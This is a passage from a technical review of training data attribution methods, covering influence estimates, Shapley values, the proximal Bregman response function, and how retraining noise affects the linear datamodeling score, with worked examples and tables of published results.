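Interactions can matter even to someone who doesn't need to know the size of an effect. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 training examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 63.0 when the examples were chosen at random, 57.3 when they were the ones with the best ordinary estimates, and 66.9 when they were chosen by the interaction-aware method, which marks down examples similar to those already chosen. A smaller experiment suggests that the ordinary estimates may do worse because they favor redundant examples. Selecting small subsets of MNIST by the ordinary estimates produced images of only a few digits, which are individually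 useful but mostly repeat one another.

### Different joint effects behind the same scores

Could better scores for individual points solve the problem? An example by Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, shows that they could not. There are four groups of training data. The trained model succeeds if it has seen group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. Writing zᵢ = 1 when group i is in the training data and 0 otherwise, the result is

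v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

The scores in this example are Shapley values, not influence estimates. A group's Shapley value is the average change in the result when the group joins the training data, over all possible orders of joining. By symmetry, each of the four groups has a Shapley value of 1/4, so any two groups total 1/2.

| Training data | Sum of Shapley values | Actual result |
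| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Groups 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The scores are exact, but they can't be used to distinguish the four pairs that succeed from the two that fail. A different model, whose result is the number of groups divided by 4, has the same Shapley values, and for that model the sums are correct for every subset. The correlation between summed scores and retraining results on pairs is undefined here, because all the predictions are equal.

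Leave-one-out effects do no better. All four are zero, as with two documents that state the same fact, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

Heidari and colleagues found the same loss of information in trained models. They divided a small transformer's training data into eight groups, two for each step of simple arithmetic chains. They then fitted datamodels, which use the results of many retrainings to predict the result for a new subset. One nonlinear datamodel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results of retraining on new subsets of four groups. When they replaced those predictions with sums of the datamodel's Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.39.

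Their tensor network datamodels represent such dependencies as sums of products, so one group's contribution can depend on the presence of many others. In a task with 24 groups, they removed all the groups that taught one step and compared the predicted change in the log probability of the right answer with the measured change. The typical error was 2.74 for an additive datamodel and 1.40 for one of the tensor networks. Both datamodels used the results of 1,024 retrainings, whereas an influence estimate needs none. That many retrainings are feasible only when the training data divide into a small number of groups and training is quick.

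### When the order is enough

A ranking is enough to decide which groups to test by retraining. If a company has 20 data sources and enough compute to retrain three times, it can pick the three sources with the largest estimates and retrain without each one to measure its effect directly. The estimates can be half as large as they should be, as long as the most influential sources rank near the top.

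To divide a fixed sum of money among the sources according to their effects, the estimates must have the right proportions as well as the right order, but they don't need the right scale. If every estimate is half the true effect, the shares come out the same. But if two sources have equal estimates and their true effects are 1.1 and 5 times those estimates, they receive equal payments although one matters more than four times as much as the other. The Spearman correlation over many sources can still be high when this happens.

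Magnitude matters whenever someone compares the estimate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a supplier withdraws its data from a company that can tolerate a rise of 0.02 in the loss. If the estimate is 0.01 and the true effect is 0.03, the company will wrongly decide that it can manage without the data. Koh and colleagues suggest that the estimate could serve as an approximate lower bound on the effect in practice. A lower bound can show that a removal would do too much damage, but not that it would be safe.

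A few retrainings can correct the scale of the estimates if the factor is roughly the same for all groups. The tester removes several groups, fits a line that predicts the measured effects from the estimated ones, and multiplies the remaining estimates by its slope. The test groups should be similar in size to the groups of interest, because the factor usually grows with the share of the data removed. They should also include some groups of near-duplicates, which are the most likely to lie far above the line.

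## Neural networks: when estimates and retraining disagree

With logistic regression, estimates on the wrong scale still usually rank removals correctly. In deep networks, the ranking is often wrong too. Basu and colleagues tested single removals in a series of networks, from one with a handful of units to one with 25 million parameters, and concluded that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile. Later researchers have disagreed about what these results mean.

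### Deeper networks, lower correlations

The smallest test used the iris dataset, which holds four measurements for each of 150 flowers. Basu and colleagues used a network small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian, so a rough inverse couldn't explain any disagreement. They trained it for 60,000 steps, each using the whole training set, and picked the test flower with the highest loss. Then they removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers, one at a time, and trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing parameters.

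The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so computing the estimates required damping, and the estimated parameter changes were far from the measured ones.

Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers lowered it too, especially at a depth of eight. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that higher curvature makes the straight-line extrapolation less accurate. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

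They then tested image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they removed the 40 training images with the largest estimates. The table lists the networks roughly in order of depth and gives Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
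| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

With 40 removals, Fisher's 95% interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from 0.45 to 0.81, so the three networks that did better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay may have done so by chance. The drop from 0.95 to 0.24 on MNIST and both of LeNet's drops without weight decay are too large to be due to chance.

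The choice of test image mattered here too. On CIFAR-10, moving from the image with the highest loss to one with a median loss lowered r from 0.81 to 0.45 for LeNet and from 0.64 to 0.25 for ResNet-18, but only from 0.67 to 0.66 for VGG13. Basu and colleagues say the precise reasons for such variations are hard to establish. They suggest that each network may need its own weight decay, whereas they used the same value for all of them.

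Their largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was below 0.15 for both test images. But two more epochs with all the training images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68 and raised it on the other by 0.07. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near as much.

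A constant shift would not have affected r, but Basu and colleagues report that the measured effects varied a great deal. They question whether removing single images is a reliable test at this scale and suggest removing groups instead. Their preliminary group tests were no better for ResNet-18, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST.

### Repeating the iris test

Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests for the effects of depth and width. Epifano and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network, with different random initialisations, and found that neither depth nor width had a significant effect on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical rigour.

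Their experiment was slightly different, though, because they retrained only the last layer of the network and computed the estimates for that layer alone. If the earlier layers are fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression on the features those layers produce, so with the usual loss the training problem is convex however deep the network is. Depth could easily matter less in this version than when every layer is retrained. They also removed the 40 flowers with the highest training loss, not the 40 most influential ones.

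On larger problems, Epifano and colleagues agreed with Basu and colleagues. Over ten repetitions, estimates and retraining correlated clearly only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and larger networks did much worse. Epifano and colleagues nevertheless suspect the test more than the estimates. When they continued training from the existing parameters (a warm start), the iris network's query loss settled smoothly, but the MNIST network's jumped about. They take the jumps to mean that the network had left the minimum where it started, which would defeat the purpose of a warm start.

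They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the estimates are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the high correlations from such tests are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Five steps between retraining and the estimate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured where the disagreement arises. They trained each network once, deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and computed six sets of parameters for each deletion. Each row of the table differs from the row above in one respect.

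| Parameters | Start from | Objective | Difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold start | Initial parameters | Training loss without the example | – |
| Warm start | Trained parameters | The same | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | Trained parameters | The same, plus a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| Proximal Bregman response | Trained parameters | Keep the current predictions but do worse on the example, with the same penalty | Non-convergence gap |
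| Linearised response | Trained parameters | A quadratic approximation of the previous objective | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | – | Approximate solution of the linearised problem | Solver error |

The warm-start gap exists because a network usually has many solutions. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, and predict ax₁ + bx₂, with two training points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that both have target 1. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1. If we delete the second point and retrain from zero (a cold start), b never changes, so the model ends at a = 1, b = 0, and its prediction at (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. If we instead continue from the trained parameters (a warm start), they don't change, because the model already fits the remaining point. The influence estimate is also zero, because the deleted point has no residual, so it matches the warm-start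 result but misses the whole drop in the cold-start prediction.

Damping causes the proximity gap. Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the retraining objective, where θₛ are the trained parameters. In a direction with curvature c, damping multiplies the estimated parameter movement by c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.001, the value used for most of the networks, damping leaves the estimated movement almost unchanged where c = 1, halves it where c = 0.001, and reduces it to about a hundredth where c = 0.00001. Damping therefore changes the relative sizes of different examples' effects as well as the overall scale.

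The non-convergence gap appears when training stops early. Suppose a model's only parameter estimates the mean of 100 numbers. Their true mean is 0, but training stopped at 0.1. Deleting a 1 and training to convergence moves the parameter to −0.010, a change of −0.110. Deleting a −1 instead moves it to +0.010, a change of −0.090. Finishing the training accounts for −0.100 of each change, and the deletions account for the remaining −0.010 and +0.010. The influence estimates, computed at 0.1, are −0.009 and +0.011, which are close to the effects of the deletions alone.

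Linearisation error is the difference between a curved path and its tangent. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues did this with the same kind of random series that Koh and Liang used, and they replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature.

The paper calls the first three differences "gaps" because each separates the answers to different questions, and calls only the last two "errors". The word "gap" is reasonable for the warm start and for early stopping. It is more generous for damping, since people add damping to make the Hessian invertible, not to find out what would happen if the parameters had to stay close to their old values.

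To measure each difference, Bae and colleagues took the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training set.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
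| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps are usually far larger than the errors, though AlexNet's proximity gap is smaller than its solver error. In further tests on MNIST, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and wider networks had less linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth. Removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the data rather than a single example sharply increased linearisation error.

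These distances measure how far the networks moved, not how much each step lowers the correlation. If finishing the training moves the network's outputs by the same large amount after every deletion, the non-convergence gap is large, but the examples may keep their order. A much smaller difference that varies from one deletion to the next can lower r more.

### The proximal Bregman response function

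The fourth row of the first table is the target that Bae and colleagues propose instead of retraining. For a deleted example z, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x.

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence,

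Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ),

which is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds its tangent at yₛ. For the squared loss ½(y − t)² this equals ½(y − yₛ)², so the target t drops out. The network is trained, in effect, on its own earlier predictions in place of the labels. For the usual classification loss, the earlier predicted probabilities replace the labels in the same way.

The second term rewards a higher loss on z, with the same weight z had in the original average. The third term is the damping penalty. The sum in the first term still includes z, so that term penalizes changing the prediction on z while the second rewards making it worse.

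Without the second term, the trained parameters are already at the minimum, even if the original training stopped early, so any movement away from them is a response to z. In the example of the mean, the PBRF without damping gives changes of −0.0091 and +0.0111, almost the same as the influence estimates.

This target also has much less retraining noise. At an ordinary minimum, the gradients of the individual examples cancel only in the full sum, so training on small random batches keeps moving the parameters. Each example's Bregman divergence is at its minimum of zero at the trained parameters, so its gradient there is also zero. The order of the batches therefore makes little difference as long as the network stays near those parameters. Bae and colleagues also used a tenth of the original learning rate for these runs, which made the steps smaller.

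### Correlations from 20 deletions

Influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with retraining for a logistic regression, but 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. For the multilayer perceptron, the same kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.974 with the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues state that they used 20 deletions in all their experiments and give no other number for these plots. Assuming that number applies, Fisher's 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.997 to 1.000 for the logistic regression, −0.42 to 0.47 for the perceptron against retraining, and 0.93 to 0.99 for the perceptron against the PBRF. The contrast is far too large to be due to chance. But the perceptron's correlation of 0.032 with retraining doesn't rule out a relationship, since a true correlation of 0.4 would also fit.

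The next table applies the same calculation to five networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 (−0.80 to −0.14) | 0.22 (−0.25 to 0.60) | 0.98 (0.95 to 0.99) |
| LeNet | −0.19 (−0.58 to 0.28) | 0.32 (−0.14 to 0.67) | 0.93 (0.83 to 0.97) |
| AlexNet | −0.16 (−0.56 to 0.30) | 0.51 (0.09 to 0.78) | 0.99 (0.97 to 1.00) |
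| VGG13 | 0.45 (0.01 to 0.74) | −0.28 (−0.64 to 0.19) | 0.98 (0.95 to 0.99) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 (−0.37 to 0.51) | 0.02 (−0.43 to 0.46) | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.92) |

The −0.55 is suspect because an appendix to the preprint gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same test, while the Pearson correlations in the other two columns are the same in both places.

The five rows together give much stronger evidence about retraining than any one row. Averaging their correlations on Fisher's scale gives −0.08 for the cold start (interval −0.28 to 0.13) and 0.17 for the warm start (interval −0.04 to 0.37). On average, the influence estimates agree poorly with single retraining runs, even allowing for the small samples.

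Some of the PBRF correlations are also misleadingly high. LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.93 but its Spearman correlation is only 0.52, so one or two large effects probably produce most of the 0.93, and Fisher's interval is too narrow.

### Failure, a different question, or noise

Influence estimates for deep networks barely correlate with retraining, which may mean that they fail to predict what a network would have been like without an example. Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates are accurate for a different question, about a small local change to a network that has already been trained. Single retraining runs may also be too noisy to show whether the estimates are right.

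Retraining noise must be part of the reason for the low correlation across the 20 random deletions. If Vary and colleagues' network is a fair comparison, their measurements imply that even a perfect estimate would have an r of only about 0.005 for random single images. The correlation of 0.032 is then no evidence against the estimates, and researchers have since recovered single-point effects by averaging over many seeds. The logistic regression doesn't help to separate the explanations, because it has no retraining noise, has only one solution and converges completely.

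But noise can't explain the iris results. Basu and colleagues used the whole training set at every step and continued from the trained parameters, so retraining involved no random ordering or new initialisation. The correlation still fell to 0.51 without weight decay, so either the estimates were inaccurate or they estimated something other than the effect of retraining.

The best evidence that the question matters comes from a test in which Bae and colleagues actually removed the example. Starting from the trained parameters, they retrained once with all the data and once without the example, then added the difference between the two results to the original parameters. Using the difference removes much of the effect of the extra training.

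| Data for a multilayer perceptron | Ordinary warm start | Difference between two warm starts | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Images of clothing | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

In all four cases the Pearson correlation rises a lot, without any Bregman divergence or damping penalty in the retraining. If the two runs used the same batch order, some of the improvement may come from cancelling noise rather than removing the effect of extra training. Either way, the improvement suggests that the estimates contain information about deletion that an ordinary warm-start test can hide.

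Agreement with the PBRF shows that the linearisation and the solver work. This is useful to someone developing a faster solver, because the PBRF separates errors in the calculation from a poor match with retraining. It doesn't show that the PBRF predicts what removing the data before training would do. In the two-parameter example, the PBRF and the influence estimate for the deleted point are both zero, although a model that had never seen the point would predict 0 instead of 1.

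Changing the target also can't bring the estimates any closer to the cold-start results, so anyone who wants to know the effect of removing data before training still doesn't have an answer. For AlexNet, the estimates had correlations of 0.99 with the PBRF and −0.16 with cold-start retraining. If both figures come from the same deletions, the PBRF's correlation with cold-start retraining must be between about −0.30 and −0.02.

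A data owner who asks what their work contributed needs to know how the network would differ if it had been trained without that work. Training a network on an example and then training it to do badly on that example doesn't undo everything it learned from it. Features the network first learned from the example may survive because it now uses them for other examples.

### How long a prediction lasts

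Schioppa and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence estimates and found that most of them can be repaired. For example, the loss doesn't have to be convex. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, there is a unique nearby path along which the gradient of the reweighted loss keeps its current value, and the influence formula gives the slope of that path. This is the usual derivation when training has converged and the gradient is zero, but the formula still describes a definite local change when training hasn't converged. For a linear model without damping, this path is the same as the PBRF's.

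For numerical problems with the inverse, they point to earlier results in which using only part of the Hessian made it easier to find mislabelled examples. Another repair is to follow the training steps. Let δₜ be the change in the parameters at step t per unit of extra weight on an example, ηₜ the learning rate, gₜ the example's gradient and Hₜ the Hessian of that step's loss. Then

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηₜgₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ.

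The term ηₜgₜ is the example's direct effect on the parameters. The last term accounts for how the already different parameters change the gradients of all the other examples. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over training, leaves this term out.

They could not repair one assumption, that a small change in the data leads to a small change in the parameters. Their upper bound on the distance between the original and the altered run grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. To see whether the two runs move apart that fast in real networks, they continued training from a checkpoint while giving 16 examples extra weight. They did this with BERT, Google's language model, on film-review sentiment and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

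The distance did grow exponentially. After a fast initial phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of BERT's distance against the summed learning rate well, with slopes between 30 and 130. At a slope of 50, the distance doubles each time the summed learning rate rises by 0.014, which takes about 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002.

They then checked how long the estimates stayed useful. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, lowered the weight of one training example at a time, and compared the changes in test loss with the estimates after each step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high, and it fell steadily. These correlations are averages over 25 repetitions for BERT and 9 for the ResNet.

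Both runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers. The correlation therefore fades even when the tester controls every source of randomness, because training amplifies small differences. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to judge influence estimates, and that testers should report how accuracy changes with the number of further training steps.

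The fading shows that the estimate can't predict where one particular run will end up after a long time, but an example may still have a predictable average effect. Two runs can drift far apart in unrelated directions while the mean over many such runs still shifts slightly with the data. Fixing the seed removes one source of variation from the comparison, but it doesn't average over runs.

### Finding mistakes and correcting them

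An estimate of a local change can still be useful if the application is local. Schioppa and colleagues used the estimates to correct wrong predictions by fine-tuning instead of retraining. They took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the right one, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. For comparison, they relabelled random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On film reviews, relabelling the influential examples corrected far more predictions. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose by only 2 per cent.

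Bae and colleagues tested a more common use, finding mislabelled data. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a reduced MNIST training set and ranked every example by its estimated effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20% uncovered more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and ranking by the PBRF did about as well. Checking a random 20% would have uncovered about 20% of them. Ranking by training loss would have been a more demanding comparison, since mislabelled examples tend to have large losses and large gradients.

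Neither result depends on predicting what retraining without the examples would do, and a person can check each flagged label directly. Researchers can also use the estimates to identify documents that might be responsible for a language model's behaviour, but testing that hypothesis requires changing the training data and retraining, preferably with more than one seed.

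## Random subsets and repeated seeds: how noise lowers the correlation

Removing large random sets makes the effects easier to detect, and retraining several times without each set reduces the noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) combines the two and has become a standard test of influence estimates. Vary and colleagues measured how much noise remains in the score and showed how to correct for it.

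### How the score works

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 together with TRAK, their own method for scoring training examples. To compute it, the tester

1. draws M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half the dataset
2. trains R models on each subset, each with a different random seed
3. picks a query and averages the R models' outputs on it, which gives a measured value for each subset
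4. adds up the estimates of the examples in each subset, which gives a predicted value
5. computes the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values across the subsets
6. repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other queries, using the same trained models, and averages the correlations.

The sum covers the examples that the tester kept. Summing over the removed examples instead would only flip the sign of the correlation, because the two sums always add up to the total for the dataset. The output therefore has to be something that rises as the model improves, such as the negative of the loss.

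Suppose four training examples have estimates of 3, 2, 1 and −1 for some query, and the tester trains on four subsets of two examples each.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of estimates | Average output | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.66 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 4 | 4 |

The estimates put the top two subsets in the wrong order, and the Spearman correlation for this query is 0.8.

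Real tests are far larger. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets and retrained the model 5 to 100 times on each, so a single dataset could require 500 to 10,000 trained models.

Two random halves of the data share about half of their members, and each example appears in about half of the subsets, alongside different examples each time. The LDS therefore tests an example's average effect across many random halves, which can differ from its effect on the full dataset. Two duplicates may both have leave-one-out effects of zero, but a random half often contains only one of them, and that one then affects the model's output. An estimate that correctly predicted zero leave-one-out effects for both would therefore get a lower LDS.

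The queries are not independent tests either, because they all use the same trained models. A model that happens to turn out badly can affect the results for many queries at once.

### The highest score that noise allows

The earlier rule for sets of documents, that noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), follows from how variances add. For a subset S, let F(S) be the output on the query averaged over all possible seeds, and let σ_F² be its variance across subsets. A single run gives F(S) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ_ε². Averaging R runs divides the noise variance by R, so the averaged output has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.

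The noise is unrelated to the summed estimate g(S), so it leaves the covariance between estimates and outputs unchanged. It only enlarges the denominator of the Pearson correlation:

observed r = Cov(g, F) / (σ_g √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)) = true r / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

The true r is the correlation the tester would find with unlimited seeds. Perfect estimates have a true r of 1, so the highest r they can be expected to reach is 1/√(1 + λ/R). Using more subsets makes the lowered r more precise but doesn't raise this limit.

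To measure λ, Vary and colleagues trained models on random halves of three datasets. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, 12,000 times on CIFAR-10, using 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. They fine-tuned BERT 8,000 times on QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 small 8,000 times on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The next table gives the median λ over the queries and the resulting r of a perfect estimate.

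| Dataset and model | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |

The Spearman limits are slightly lower, at about 0.46, 0.75 and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. The difference between the datasets probably has to do with where training starts. The image classifiers start from random parameters, while every BERT or GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained model.

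Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because noise lowers the correlation more on some datasets than on others. With five seeds, an observed r of 0.50 corresponds to a true r of 0.65 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.51 on QNLI. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer because, for any given query, the noise lowers all their correlations by the same factor.

Some scores also stay low after correcting for noise. On WikiText-2, influence estimates averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds. Correcting this for a λ of 0.39 raises it only to about 0.48. Nearly all of the remaining gap to 1 must come from errors in the estimates or from joint effects that a sum can't capture.

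### Subtracting the noise

Runs on the same subset differ only in their seeds, so the variation among them gives an estimate of the noise. Vary and colleagues compute the variance among the R runs on each subset and average it over the subsets to get σ_ε². They then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs to get σ_F² and use σ_F² in the denominator of r.

For example, suppose a tester trains two models on each subset. The variance between runs on the same subset is 3.43 on average, and the two-run averages have a variance of 2.715 across subsets. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 1.715, which leaves 2.715 − 1.715 = 1 for the true effects. Correcting for this noise raises an observed r of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(2.715 / 1) = 0.49.

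The correction needs only two seeds per subset, so 600 training runs on CIFAR-10 can cover 300 subsets. A tester who relies on averaging alone needs more seeds per subset, which leaves fewer subsets. With the same 600 runs, using 5 seeds for each of 120 subsets makes r about 23 per cent too low. Using 20 seeds for each of 30 subsets reduces the shortfall to 8 per cent, but a correlation across 30 subsets is imprecise.

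Vary and colleagues prove bounds on the typical error of both approaches. With N runs in total, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/3) for averaging, even with the best split between seeds and subsets, and like N^(−1/2) for the correction. Halving the bound takes eight times as many runs with averaging and four times as many with the correction. In their tests on CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds left much less bias than averaging over 20.

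Most published scores use a fixed number of seeds, often five, so they include some noise. A tester can make a new score comparable with them by estimating the true r and λ from two seeds per subset, then dividing the true r by √(1 + λ/5). This reproduced the five-seed score as accurately as measuring it directly, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings, depending on the dataset and the attribution method.

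The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The retraining seeds must be independent of one another and of any randomness in the estimates. If the tester computes the estimates from models that share seeds with the retrained ones, the noise may no longer be unrelated to the estimates.
- The bounds assume that the results for different subsets are independent. On WikiText-2, every subset used the same seeds. A seed that raises the output equally for all subsets doesn't affect the correlation, so Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's average before measuring the noise.
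- The conversion to a Spearman correlation assumes a joint normal distribution. The results on QNLI and WikiText-2 did not quite follow one, but the resulting error was below 0.006.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the noise is much larger than the effects, because the estimated σ_F² can then by chance be close to zero or even negative. Dividing by a number close to zero greatly inflates r. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the estimate fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double r. If λ/R is above 3, the correction therefore removes only part of the noise's effect on the score.

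### Too few subsets, and noisy estimates

A Spearman correlation from a small number of subsets is too close to zero on average, even without retraining noise. If ρ is the value for an unlimited number of subsets, the expected value for M subsets is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1),

where τ is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of subsets that the estimates put in the right order minus the share that they put in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than ρ. For normally distributed values with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333, so the expected score is 0.393 with 4 subsets, 0.469 with 32 and 0.478 with 100.

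Solving for ρ gives the correction, which dates back to Hoeffding in 1948:

corrected score = ((M + 1) × observed Spearman − 3 × observed Kendall) / (M − 2).

It assumes that the tester drew the subsets independently and that there are no ties.

A bias of 0.01 would hardly matter for one query, because random error would be much larger. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the random error but not the bias. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2 per cent of the score. They measured this error against the score for all 300 subsets, so it doesn't include the effect of retraining noise on that score. Four subsets would be too few for a single query, because a Spearman correlation of four pairs can take only eleven values.

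The estimates also vary from run to run, because they depend on the particular trained model. Averaging them over E models raises r for the same reason. If c is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the noise-free estimates, then r is approximately its limit for very many models divided by √(1 + c/E). Two models are often enough to estimate c, since the difference between their estimates contains only noise. On all three datasets, Vary and colleagues used small groups of models to predict the scores of larger groups to within 0.008.

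These savings help a tester who removes half of the data, but they barely help with single images because the noise ratio is so large. Even with a perfect estimate, reaching an r of 0.9 takes about 4.3λ seeds. That is 15 seeds for random halves of CIFAR-10. For single images, using the earlier estimate of about 43,000 for λ, it is more than 180,000 seeds for every image removed.

### Recovering the effects of single points

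In a small dataset, each example has a larger effect, so the test becomes feasible. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) removed single examples from a dataset about concrete strength and, for each removal, retrained a small network many times. For a fixed query, they compared the average output of the retrained networks with the predicted average.

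With single runs, the correlation was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds. They used independent seeds for the original and the retrained networks, so the agreement doesn't depend on keeping the runs similar. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy".

Mlodozeniec and colleagues made the predictions in this test with the step-by-step calculation that Schioppa and colleagues also described, rather than with the influence formula. The step-by-step calculation takes more computation but doesn't assume that training has converged. In another experiment on the same data, they found that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of influence functions late in training. They also prove that, under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, the step-by-step method converges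 to the influence formula, except for a component in directions in which the loss is flat.

The result supports the view that noise made good estimates look poor in earlier leave-one-out tests, but the evidence is limited to one query and one small network.

### Paired seeds

Using the same seeds for every removal can greatly reduce the number of runs. Write the query loss after removing example i and training with seed s as

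Fᵢ + aₛ + bᵢₛ,

where Fᵢ is the average over seeds. The term aₛ is the part of the noise that is the same whichever example is missing, for instance because some initial parameters lead to a worse model. The term bᵢₛ is the rest.

If each removal has its own seeds, both aₛ and bᵢₛ add noise. If all removals use the same seeds, the average of aₛ adds the same constant to every measured value, which doesn't change r. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 1, aₛ has a variance of 90 and bᵢₛ has a variance of 10. With 50 seeds, a perfect estimate would have an r of 0.58 with separate seeds and 0.91 with shared seeds.

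Testers usually also train a model on all the data with each seed and subtract its loss. This gives effects of the right size and sign, but it doesn't change the ranking of the removals for a query, because it subtracts the same number from each.

Pairing helps only if the runs stay similar. If removing an example shifts every later example by one place, the later batches differ between the two runs, and most of the noise ends up in bᵢₛ. Schioppa and colleagues found that even with identical batches, training can amplify the small difference that the missing example makes.

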